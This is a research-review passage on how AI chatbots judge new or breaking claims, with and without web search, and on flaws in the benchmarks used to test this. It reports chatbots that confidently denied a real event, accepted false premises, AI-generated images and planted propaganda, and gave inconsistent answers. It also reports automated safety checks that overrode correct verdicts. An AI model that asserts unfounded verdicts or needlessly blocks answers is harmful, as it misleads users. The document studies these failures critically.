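On more ordinary claims, models can guess very well. Without search, Gemini 3 Flash placed 81.4% of VeriTaS claims from the first quarter of 2026 in the correct third of the scale, a year after its training cutoff. Some of those claims could probably be answered from older facts, and others may have been easy because a rumour tends to sound less plausible than its correction. GPT-5.2 placed only 42.0% correctly, but its squared error was slightly higher (0.701 against 0.632), so most of its misses must have been noncommittal answers rather than verdicts at the wrong end of the scale. Someone who wants a model to avoid firm verdicts when it lacks the evidence might prefer GPT-5.2.

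Models can also use a claim's style to guess whether it is true. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, had GPT-4o-mini play various American adults and rate claims about events after its October 2023 cutoff for believability on a seven-point scale. Where the model's self-reports indicated no factual basis for judging the false claims, it rated true claims only 0.28 points higher than false ones. The gap grew to 1.66 points after it received a briefing on common persuasion techniques, with a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false.

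The briefing contained nothing about the events, so the model had become better at judging the claims by their style or plausibility. GPT-4o had written all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, which may have made them easier to tell apart. A model that does well on such a test might fail on a false claim written in the style of a news agency.

### Asking a model what it relied on

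Guo and colleagues also asked the model what it based its verdicts on. In their October 2026 study, GPT-4o-mini judged 800 false claims about events after its training cutoff and chose one of four bases for each verdict.

| Basis the model gave | Claims |
|---|---|
| No reliable basis | 398 |
| General knowledge of the topic | 370 |
| Resemblance to a familiar conspiracy theory | 31 |
| A specific fact from training | 1 |

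For example, general knowledge was enough to reject a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips in people, regardless of what had happened at its latest meeting. Using general knowledge this way, as in the argument about Barron Trump's age, is a sensible way to judge a new claim, but it doesn't show that a model can follow the news.

In the believability test, the gap between true and false claims was 1.27 points where the model had cited general knowledge, compared with 0.28 where it had cited no reliable basis. Testers could use this question to sort claims before a test, alongside a comparison of evidence like that of He and colleagues. However, a model's stated reasons may not describe how it reached its verdict, and Guo and colleagues could not check them against the training data. They also asked the question only about false claims, so the results don't measure how often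 a model would cite general knowledge while rejecting a true claim.

### Denying what happened

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. When Wired asked ChatGPT about it hours later, it replied, "That didn't happen." The version Wired used had a training cutoff in September 2024. Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that any sensational claims the user had seen were probably misinformation. The Tow Center, which studies journalism and technology at Columbia University, describes Wired's test in its CJR article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026).

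ChatGPT's training data ended in 2024, so it couldn't contain evidence against foreign troops seizing Maduro in 2026. The claim still looked false, because foreign troops rarely seize a sitting president and the data showed Maduro still in office. Without search, the only justified answer was that ChatGPT had no way to determine whether the claim was true.

Wired called the denials expected behaviour for models with old training data. The Tow Center disagreed because ChatGPT could search the web. When its researchers asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. The model needed to search because its training data was old, but the denial happened because it answered without searching. AI companies don't disclose how their systems decide when a question needs a search.

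Tests without search show the same tendency to doubt true claims on a larger scale. In a sample of 240 XFacta posts, GPT-4o correctly identified 90.8% of the fake posts but only 50.8% of the real ones. On VeriTaS claims from early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error was 0.049 on false or misleading claims and 1.210 on acceptable ones. But Gemini 2.0 Flash recognised more of the real XFacta posts than the fake ones, and Claude Opus 4.6's errors on VeriTaS were more evenly divided between the two groups of claims.

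A model with this kind of suspicion scores well on a benchmark of mostly false claims. To detect the suspicion, testers need true claims that sounded unlikely when they first appeared, as Maduro's capture did. Corrected rumours are a poor substitute because correction usually removes whatever made them surprising. Popular articles that professionals rate as they come out, as in Aslett and colleagues' study, would supply better test claims.

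## How much does web search improve a model's verdicts?

Search helps a great deal with recent facts that nobody disputes. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, quizzed chatbots on the day's BBC stories in February 2026, and turning search off lowered their accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points. The gain can look even larger on the political claims that fact-checkers deal with, but much of it comes from finding a published fact-check of the same claim. When Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, removed fact-checking sites and kept only pages they could date to before the claim, web evidence raised one small model's accuracy by about three points.

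### One failed search, step by step

A model can search the web and still reach the wrong verdict. Walters and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether the statement "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" was accurate. Luna searched the web and said it was, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

The trouble began with the query, "site:paypal.com Alex Chriss CEO PayPal leadership". It included the name Luna was supposed to be checking, which favoured pages that mention Chriss, and it searched only PayPal's site, which excluded every news outlet that had reported the change. The search engine returned 18 results. Luna opened none of them and relied on the snippets, the line or two of text under each link. The snippets evidently did not correct what Luna had presumably learned in training, when Chriss still had the job. Luna then cited an outdated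 article on PayPal's site, an official source that would probably make a reader trust the answer more.

Failures like this were rare. Search raised the models' accuracy on such statements by 27 to 42 points. With its normal web search, Luna correctly judged 97.5% of those on which it gave a verdict.

### Which steps fail most often

Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages. With search, accuracy ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Without search, the chatbots still got 51% to 61% of the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service right. Guessing among the five options would score 20%, so background knowledge helps a lot even on same-day news. The multiple-choice format also helped. On one day's questions in April, accuracy fell from about 87% to 70% when the chatbots had to answer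 without a list of options.

To find out what had gone wrong, the team had three language models sort all 1,497 errors by cause.

| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found little or nothing relevant | 38.8% |
| It found a source on the same topic with different details | 32.7% |
| The chatbot had the information but gave a malformed answer | 9.2% |
| It overrode the source with its own beliefs or reasoning | 8.2% |
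| It attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| It misread the right source | 3.3% |
| It confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| It dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

All three sorters agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the figures for the smaller categories are rough. But the first two rows, where the chatbot never had the right source to read, add up to 71.5% of the errors, and misreading the right source was uncommon.

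The second row needs careful interpretation because answers were graded against BBC articles. One BBC Hindi story reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language maritime sources put the figure at 10% to 12%. A chatbot that gave the higher figure was marked wrong, though it may have been right. When two sources give different figures for a death toll, the verdict can similarly depend on which one the search engine ranks higher, and the user won't know that another figure exists. Every chatbot was least accurate on Hindi questions, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with at least 89% for each other region, and the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

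The wording of a question can also misdirect a search. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions about real events, for instance by attributing a liberal think tank's estimate to the Heritage Foundation. Four chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions, but between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. Often they accepted the false detail and looked for an answer that fitted it. These questions didn't invite the model to check the detail, as "is this true?" would, but people also ask follow-up questions that take a false claim for granted, such as why something happened when it didn't.

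### Answering from snippets

Walters and colleagues also gave Luna and six open-weight model configurations the same list of ten search results for each fact. The share of searches in which a model opened no page ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b. Luna opened no page in 9.9% of these searches, compared with 53.6% when it used its own search tool.

When models answered without opening a page, their answers were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. This difference doesn't prove that opening pages prevents mistakes, because the model that opened the fewest, qwen3-8b, was also one of the smallest and may have made more mistakes for other reasons.

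A further experiment, using 50 false claims that placed an athlete at a former club, gives better evidence. When gemma-4-31b had to find the athlete's Wikipedia page in the search results, it accepted 14 of the claims, all without opening a page. When the researchers put the same page in the prompt, it accepted none. The number accepted by gpt-oss-20b fell from 11 of 47 to one of 50. Qwen3-8b still accepted eight of 49, down from 16.

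The risk of relying on snippets depends on the subject. For about seven in ten of the sports facts, at least one snippet named the athlete's new club, but for about as many, at least one named the old club. A model that reads only the snippets will often have little basis for choosing between the two clubs. For changes to drug labels, the snippets contained the new wording only 8% of the time, so the model usually had to open a page to find it.

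Citations were also least reliable when the model's answer was outdated. On questions that asked for sources, the cited page contradicted 27 of the 33 outdated answers but only six of the 694 current ones. Readers could therefore have caught many of the outdated answers by clicking the link, though not in the PayPal case, where the cited article was also outdated.

### How an old answer can win

A language model can give an outdated answer even when the right page is in its input. To investigate why, researchers can look at the model's layers, each of which revises the result of the one before. Translating these intermediate results into rankings of possible next words gives a rough picture of how an answer develops. Walters and colleagues did this for questions about footballers and other athletes who had changed clubs.

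The researchers' prompt about the footballer Anthony Gordon began with a list of facts, including that he played for Newcastle United. His current Wikipedia page, which lists Barcelona as his club, came next. The prompt ended with "Anthony Gordon plays for", and the researchers tracked how both clubs ranked in each layer. They also ran the prompt without the Wikipedia page to measure the page's effect.

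When qwen3-8b answered such prompts correctly, the new club moved ahead of the old one in the upper layers and stayed ahead. When it answered incorrectly, the new club still moved ahead at first, but the old one overtook it in the last few layers. Gpt-oss-20b showed the same reversal. When gemma-4-31b answered incorrectly, the old club led throughout.

The page raised the new club's score even when the model still answered with the old club, so the model had not simply ignored the page. The page also lowered the old club's score when the model answered correctly, but it did so far less when the model answered wrongly, and not at all in gemma-4-31b's wrong answers.

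These measurements show what happened inside the models but not why, because the researchers did not alter the layers to see whether the answer changed. The prompts also stated the old club, so the page contradicted both another line of the prompt and the model's memory. A similar conflict arises when a user pastes in a false claim and asks about it.

All the facts in this study were undisputed, and Suzgun and colleagues' questions also had settled answers. Once a model finds that a player has moved or a company has a new chief executive, it only has to use the newer information. Doing so doesn't settle who fired the missile at Minab, because the newest statement may be a denial from one of the parties.

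### PolitiFact's verdicts as the test

Political claims are more often in dispute. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 statements that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels or answer "not enough information", which never counted as correct.

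Without access to outside sources, the standard models had macro F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3, while guessing among the six labels can reach 0.17. Models that reason step by step before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. The best of these, OpenAI's o1, scored 0.38.

DeVerna and colleagues then let some models search the web. Separately, they had GPT-3.5 summarise 24,451 PolitiFact articles and gave each model the summaries that best matched the claim. The table shows macro F1 for the models they tested both ways, with six summaries per claim.

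| Model | Closed-book | Web search | Summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35 (before rounding), while the two Gemini models scored slightly lower with it. The summaries helped all four models far more consistently. GPT-4o mini scored lower with search and the summaries together than with the summaries alone.

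The Gemini result probably reflects a search feature that barely worked. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and the Thinking version never did. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash was citing sources in 98% of its answers to Suzgun and colleagues' questions and had the highest accuracy of the six chatbots. All of the models in DeVerna and colleagues' study are now old, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The test's design is a bigger problem than their age, because it would also inflate a newer model's scores.

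### Verdict leakage

Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. For 98% of claims, the six summaries supplied included the one for the matching article, so the models could nearly always find the official answer by identifying the summary about the claim and repeating its label. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, still scored only 0.44 at best.

The score of 0.90 therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o can weigh evidence. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by a lack of access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. Their experiment can't support that conclusion because it gave the models the verdict along with the information. A fairer test would leave out both the verdict and the article's conclusion, which GPT-3.5 was instructed to focus on in its summaries.

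Verdict leakage also affects the scores for web search. A search can return a published fact-check of the claim being tested, and the model can copy its verdict. Even without the summaries, GPT-4o cited PolitiFact's original article in 46% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini did so in 44%. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a more general form, "explicit answer leakage", in which a search returns both a test question and its correct answer.

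A rough calculation shows how much leakage could matter. GPT-4o mini with search chose PolitiFact's label 61% of the time. If it was right whenever it cited the original article, it was right on only about 30% of the other claims, hardly better than its 27% without search. GPT-4o was right on 77% overall, and the same assumption gives about 58% on the other claims, well above its 27% without search. Search may have helped GPT-4o in other ways, but the model could also have read the article without citing it or found the verdict quoted elsewhere. If some of the answers that cited the article were wrong, both models did better on the other claims than these figures suggest.

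GPT-4o's agreement with PolitiFact is also suspiciously high. With search and the summaries, it gave the same rating as PolitiFact on 92% of claims, while other fact-checking outlets did so only about two-thirds of the time. Anyone working independently seems unlikely to predict PolitiFact's choice between "half true" and "mostly false" that reliably.

Copying a verdict can still be useful. Many rumours recur for years, and a model can help someone who asks about an old one by finding the fact-check and reporting its findings. But it can't do this right after an event, when nobody has checked the claim yet. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test breaking news and that models might do worse on it.

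### The political leaning of cited sources

DeVerna and colleagues also found that the GPT search models relied most on fact-checking sites, followed by news outlets and government pages. According to Stanford's summary of the study, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, nearly 99% of the sources were "generally credible" by the ratings of NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess news sites.

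The sources also leaned left. The measure of leaning is based on links people shared on Twitter between 2011 and 2022. It runs from −1 for a site only Democrats shared to +1 for a site only Republicans shared. PolitiFact, the most cited source, scores about −0.3. The lean remained after the researchers excluded PolitiFact.

They offer several explanations without choosing between them. The models might prefer left-leaning sources, or their search systems might rank those sources higher. Or the cause could be which sources are available to cite, for example if the more accurate ones tend to have more left-leaning audiences. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by comparing the models' citations with ordinary search results for the same claims, and with the sources that fact-checkers of different political leanings used.

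The measure is based on who shares a site, not what the site publishes, so a page of health statistics would count as left-leaning if mostly Democrats shared it. A lean in the sources also doesn't establish a lean in the verdicts. To detect that, one would have to check whether the models, compared with PolitiFact, were harsher on Republicans' statements than on Democrats'. PolitiFact's critics wouldn't accept its verdicts as the standard for that test. On a contested political claim, people on one side may reasonably distrust a verdict that rests mostly on sources the other side reads, even if every fact in it is correct.

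### Searching without the fact-checks

One way to prevent verdict leakage is to restrict the search to pages published before the claim. In *ClaimCheck*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) built a system that does this with Google's search engine. A small model, Qwen3-4B, writes the queries, summarises each useful page, combines the summaries, searches again if something is missing, and then gives a verdict. The table compares this system with others on the 500 claims in AVeriTeC's development set.

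| System | Language model | Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | GPT-4o mini | None | 46.8% |
| Model alone | Qwen3-4B | None | 52.0% |
| Model alone | GPT-4o | None | 53.2% |
| DEFAME | GPT-4o | Web search | 70.5% |
| PASS-FC | GPT-4o | Web search | 72.0% |
| InFact | GPT-4o | AVeriTeC's stored web pages | 72.4% |
| Model with search | GPT-4o | Web search, any date | 74.6% |
| HerO | Llama 3.1 70B | AVeriTeC's stored web pages | 75.2% |
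| ClaimCheck | Qwen3-4B | Web search, pages from before the claim | 76.4% |

A system that called every claim "refuted" would score 61%, higher than any of the three models scored without evidence, so it is a better baseline for the other systems. With 500 claims, each score has a margin of error of almost four points either way, so the top few systems are too close to rank. GPT-4o with unrestricted search often retrieved the fact-checks that AVeriTeC's claims came from, but still did no better than ClaimCheck.

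Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 24 points higher with search in ClaimCheck, a system that also has the model reason at length at every stage. When Putta and colleagues turned this reasoning off, accuracy on a sample of 100 claims fell from 75% to 54%, about what the model scored with no evidence. The sample is small, but it suggests that search did little for Qwen3-4B unless the model also reasoned about what it found. Reasoning mattered most when the model summarised the pages and gave its final verdict.

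Restricting searches by date also doesn't reliably keep out later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 questions from a forecasting site and used Google's date filter to look for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse (81% and 55%).

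Web pages change after their publication date, and search engines' date filters don't always account for this. One question from 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter returned an article from 2016 whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023.

El Lahib and colleagues found more leaks for older questions, affecting 46% of pages for questions from 2021 and 27% for those from 2025. AVeriTeC's development claims are from 2020 or earlier, so ClaimCheck's searches probably returned some later information too. El Lahib and colleagues collected about 100 pages per question, so if ClaimCheck read fewer, it should have encountered fewer leaks per claim. Researchers still use these filters. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026), which tests fact-checking programs on 199 dated claims, relies on them to exclude later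 pages. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds a second model, which reads the text of each result and discards any that describes later events.

### Separating hindsight from evidence

Lu and Setiawan used the web evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected instead of a search engine. They removed anything from fact-checking sites and worked out when each remaining page had appeared. Then they asked Qwen3-14B whether 2,513 claims were true or false, giving it different amounts of this evidence.

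The model was right 75.3% of the time with no evidence, 78.2% with evidence from before the claim, and 84.4% with evidence from any date. Most of the improvement therefore came from pages that appeared after the claim or had no reliable date.

For 54% of the claims, Lu and Setiawan found no page that was definitely older than the claim, so the model had nothing to read in the restricted test. If it did as well on those claims as it would have from memory, earlier evidence improved its accuracy by about six points on the other claims. Adding the later and undated pages improved accuracy on those other claims by another 3.1 points. Lu and Setiawan treat that as the most that hindsight could have contributed, because some of the undated pages may have been older than the claim.

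These gains are much smaller than those in the BBC test, partly because the model already knew about many of the events from training. Good early reporting could help much more with claims from after the model's training cutoff. According to Lu and Setiawan, no dataset yet combines such claims with dated evidence, so nobody has measured this properly.

Sometimes a model should be given later evidence. Someone who asks in July about a strike in February should get an answer that draws on everything reporters have found since. *RAEGNet* (2026), which tests the detection of fake news in text and images, keeps facts that came to light later but excludes fact-checking sites and any page that states a verdict on the claim. It filters using a list of phrases, then a language model to catch less obvious cases. This is a good way to test whether a model can reach its own verdict on an older claim,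 but testing how it would have done on the first day requires excluding the later facts too.

### When the evidence is there but the verdict is wrong

A verdict can be wrong because the search failed or because the model misjudged what it found. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by giving the same model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, either the annotators' evidence or a large archive of web pages to search.

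On 100 AVeriTeC claims, the model's accuracy was 65% with the annotators' evidence and 36% with pages retrieved from the archive. The pages the annotators cited were all in the archive for only 39 claims, and the search gave the model all of them for only six. Letting the model plan its searches or search again didn't clearly help. The best of these methods reached 42% with about ten times as many model calls, and the improvement over 36% could be due to chance. The change in format may also explain some of the drop from 65%, because the annotators had written short answers to specific questions, while the archive held raw web pages.

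Even 65% is slightly lower than the 66% that a system would get by calling all these claims refuted, though that system would never recognise a true claim. Much of the remaining error occurred even when the system had the evidence. Across AVeriTeC and two collections of claims based on Wikipedia, it answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the annotators had judged supported or refuted, and it had all of the annotators' evidence for 33 of them.

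In 18 of those 33 cases, the model had given a firm verdict and the system's own safety checks overruled it. One check, meant to confirm that quotations were genuine, blocked a correct verdict on when Milwaukee County "declared" its first coronavirus case, because it wrongly treated that word as a sign that the claim was quoting someone.

In the other 15 cases, the model itself abstained. Four involved stories that had started on satirical or fake news sites. The annotators treated that origin as enough to refute the story, but the model's explanation was that the evidence didn't address whether the event had happened. Snopes and PolitiFact can disagree over the burden of proof in the same way, and more searching would not settle the disagreement.

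Small differences between systems may also be due to chance. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same system twice on identical evidence, 20 of 293 verdicts changed, although overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

Systems have had the most trouble with claims that the evidence doesn't settle. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on either the "not enough evidence" or the "conflicting" label. A system can do well on AVeriTeC overall without recognising such claims, because they make up less than 15% of the development set. They are probably much more common among claims about yesterday's events.

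## What happens when evidence is still missing, changing or planted?

A careful judge's verdict on a new claim should change over the first days because the evidence changes. In the earlier invented example, a post says "Yesterday's strike killed 40 civilians", and the strike turns out to have killed 34 people, 29 of them civilians. The table adds invented reports from the days in between.

| Stage | What anyone could find | A sound verdict |
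|---|---|---|
| No reports (first hour) | The post and copies of it | Not enough evidence |
| Conflicting reports (first day) | A hospital counts 22 bodies, a local official says 45 people died, and an army says it hit only fighters | The strike happened. Counts of the dead run from 22 to 45, and nobody has established how many were civilians |
| Corrections (first weeks) | The hospital raises its count to 31, and the official withdraws the 45 because some names were on the list twice | At least 31 people died. The figure of 40 civilians has no good source |
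| Settled record (months later) | A list of 34 names, with each person's role | The strike killed many civilians, but 40 is too high |

These verdicts differ, but none of them is a mistake. A model that answered "false" in the first hour would have been right about the number only by luck, and would have led many readers to think there was no strike. On the first day, "not enough evidence" would be too cautious an answer to the whole post, since even the army admits to a strike. A model still quoting the official's 45 a month later would be wrong because the figure was out of date. Public replies on X stay visible after the evidence changes, so an answer should give its date and name the count it relies on.

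### A test that cuts off the evidence

An ordinary benchmark gives each claim one correct label, so it can't capture missing, changing or planted evidence. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark whose correct labels depend on the date. They collected 737 events from the "World" section of Google News in November 2025 and 25,064 pieces of evidence, with cutoffs three days before each event's headline date, on that date, and three days after it. OpenAI's o4-mini then wrote 4,392 claims about the events, split almost evenly among "real", "fake" and "ambiguous", and human reviewers checked and corrected them.

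LiveFact gives a model a claim, a short background note and the evidence up to one of the three cutoffs, and the model picks one of the three labels. LiveFact scores that label in two ways. Classification mode compares it with the final answer, whatever the cutoff, while inference mode compares it with the label a human expert could have justified from the evidence supplied. Suppose a claim correctly states that a minister resigned on the 12th, but the evidence stops on the 9th. The correct label is "real" in classification mode and "ambiguous" in inference mode.

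Inference mode is the better test of judgement, but its accuracy figures are easy to misread. Three days before the headline date, the correct label for 3,698 of the 4,392 claims was "ambiguous", so a program that always gave that answer would be 84% accurate. The table compares that program with four of the 18 models in the main test, all in inference mode. Macro F1 is out of 100.

| Judge | Accuracy, three days before | Macro F1, three days before | Accuracy, three days after | Macro F1, three days after |
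|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "ambiguous" | 84.2% | 30.5 | 33.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8% | 60.9 | 71.9% | 69.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7% | 64.2 | 77.3% | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7% | 60.3 | 50.1% | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.7% | 33.5 | 69.4% | 63.9 |

No model had higher early accuracy than a program that always answers that a claim can't be judged yet. Macro F1 separates the models from this program because the program never identifies any of the 694 claims that already had an answer, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B identified many of them. Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite error, and its score is so low that it must have given a firm verdict on at least 72% of the claims that nobody could yet judge.

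A good judge has to do well both early on and once the evidence is in, so rewarding caution alone can be misleading. Xu and colleagues measure awareness of uncertainty by subtracting a model's early classification accuracy from its early inference accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored highest on this measure, with a gap of 38 points, but it was right only half the time once the evidence was in.

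The overall ranking has a related flaw. It averages twelve scores, including two from classification mode three days before the event, where a model gains by guessing how the news will turn out. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a high score there may reflect prior bias or "clairvoyant guessing", but they still include both scores in the average. GPT-5.2 ranks fourth overall, but without those two scores it would tie for first with Qwen3-235B, at 76.8.

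Of the 2,919 LiveFact claims that ended up real or fake, 24% had sufficient evidence three days before the headline, 96% on the day, and over 99% three days later. Almost all the uncertainty was gone by the day of the headline, whereas at Minab that took months. LiveFact's claims were probably settled so early because o4-mini wrote them after reading all the evidence, including the latest, and so wrote claims that the evidence could answer. LiveFact therefore covers the top and bottom rows of the strike table well but the two in between poorly.

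The evidence is also thin, because for copyright reasons the dataset keeps only page titles, source names and publication times. A model can't compare a hospital's count with an official's when both figures are in the body of an article. o4-mini wrote the background notes from the full evidence too, so some of them may hint at what happened later.

### Before and after a fact-check appears

LiveFact gives models the evidence, but in Full Fact's trial they have to find it themselves. Reporters question chatbots just before publishing a fact-check, usually when no outlet has covered the claim. In August 2026, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the trial's first five months. It had questioned Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5 through developer APIs.

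Of the 39 entries on the list, 33 are from before publication and six are from after, and a single entry can cover wrong answers from up to four models. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the list. It also asked only about claims it was about to debunk or correct, so the list leaves out cases where a model rejects a claim that is surprising but true.

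In the second half of the trial, reporters asked the same questions again after publishing their articles, and many answers improved. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, and all three gave corrected answers. Grok also dropped its claim that an AI image of burning ambulances was a real photo, and cited Full Fact's article. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still described a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as genuine. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani but wrongly added that he was not the mayor of New York.

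The improvement shows how much the models' verdicts depended on fact-checks that had already been published. It also weakens Google's reply. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel most people don't use, and said that Gemini "consistently debunked" the claims when it retried them on the Gemini website. But the fact-checks were online by then. The retest may show that the consumer product is better at finding fact-checks, but it doesn't show how the product would have answered before they were published.

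OpenAI made a stronger objection, that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Models that couldn't open the posts may have guessed what was in them, which could explain why ChatGPT described an AI-generated picture of a political rally in Wigan as a car boot sale and Gemini 3.1 Pro described it as the back of a bus. That doesn't excuse the answers, since a model that can't see a picture could say so, and members of the public paste links too.

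### When the answer changes and the evidence doesn't

Changing a verdict is sound only if there is a reason for it. An older case from X shows how much a chatbot's verdicts can change without one. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June 2025. One AI-generated video, supposedly showing Tel Aviv's airport in ruins, had over 6.8 million views. The uploader dared people to check it with Grok. They asked 353 times, and Grok replied 312 times.

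Grok told one user that the airport had been hit and another that it had not, sometimes within the same minute. Before X attached a user-written community note, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed damage in Tel Aviv, and another 3% accepted the damage but placed it at a different airport. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of its appearance and used it 67 times to call the video inauthentic, but still sometimes told people the footage looked real.

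The arrival of the note was a good reason to change the answer, but two replies from the same minute can differ without any such reason. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, and a small difference in the question can change the search results, so the same model with access to the same web can support either side. The people asking had no way to notice, because most of them would have looked only at their own reply. When a newspaper gets a story wrong, by contrast, every reader gets the same mistake and any of them can complain.

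Grok could also be consistent, as in more than 170 replies about a post claiming that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. It said that it could not verify the claim. This was reasonable, although a thorough check might have found the same author's earlier version of the post, which was an April Fools' joke.

All of that evidence is from 2025, and Grok has changed since. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which the charity Full Fact published in October 2026, provides newer evidence on consistency. It is the first report from a benchmark for which the charity's staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

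Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. But some chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

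Most of these questions are easier than questions about breaking news, since the right answer to a question about voter ID seldom changes overnight. This makes the benchmark good for detecting random drift, but it would be harder to use on a developing story. Full Fact grades chatbots on consistency (giving materially the same answer over time) and timeliness (reflecting current information). A model asked every day about the invented strike should fail the consistency test in the first week if it keeps up with the evidence. To grade it fairly, someone would have to record the evidence available each day and check whether the answer changed when the evidence did, as LiveFact does with its three cutoffs.

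### False stories that arrive first

People also sometimes plant false evidence. They publish an invented story on a website that looks like a news outlet, copy it to other sites, and promote it through social media accounts. Reliable outlets have no event to report, so anyone who searches for the story finds mostly the planted pages. A model that treats ten of these pages as ten independent sources will rate the story as well supported.

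False evidence can be planted on a large scale. A 2024 audit used false stories from 167 websites posing as local American newspapers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow, created the network.

The ratings company NewsGuard recently asked chatbots in Mandarin how many people had signed a petition to impeach Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te. DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that over a third of the population had. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, which belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites reportedly under the Chinese government's control. In another test, ChatGPT was asked a similar question in English and answered that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, and that nobody had publicly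 audited them. The number of pages repeating a figure is very weak evidence that it is true, and ChatGPT did better because it considered where the figure came from.

That other test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), is the most favourable recent evidence about chatbots and propaganda. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July 2026, they put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access.

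An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For instance, all six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

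Meta AI gave a muddled answer when asked whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which never ran it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine. The answer did include a caveat that Meta AI could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, which many readers would not have reached.

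NPR also ran the questions through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. A page of search results passed unless every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, even if most people would never click the accurate one. Chatbots still failed less often than search pages, counting only the chatbot answers that did not challenge the story at all. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links themselves. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

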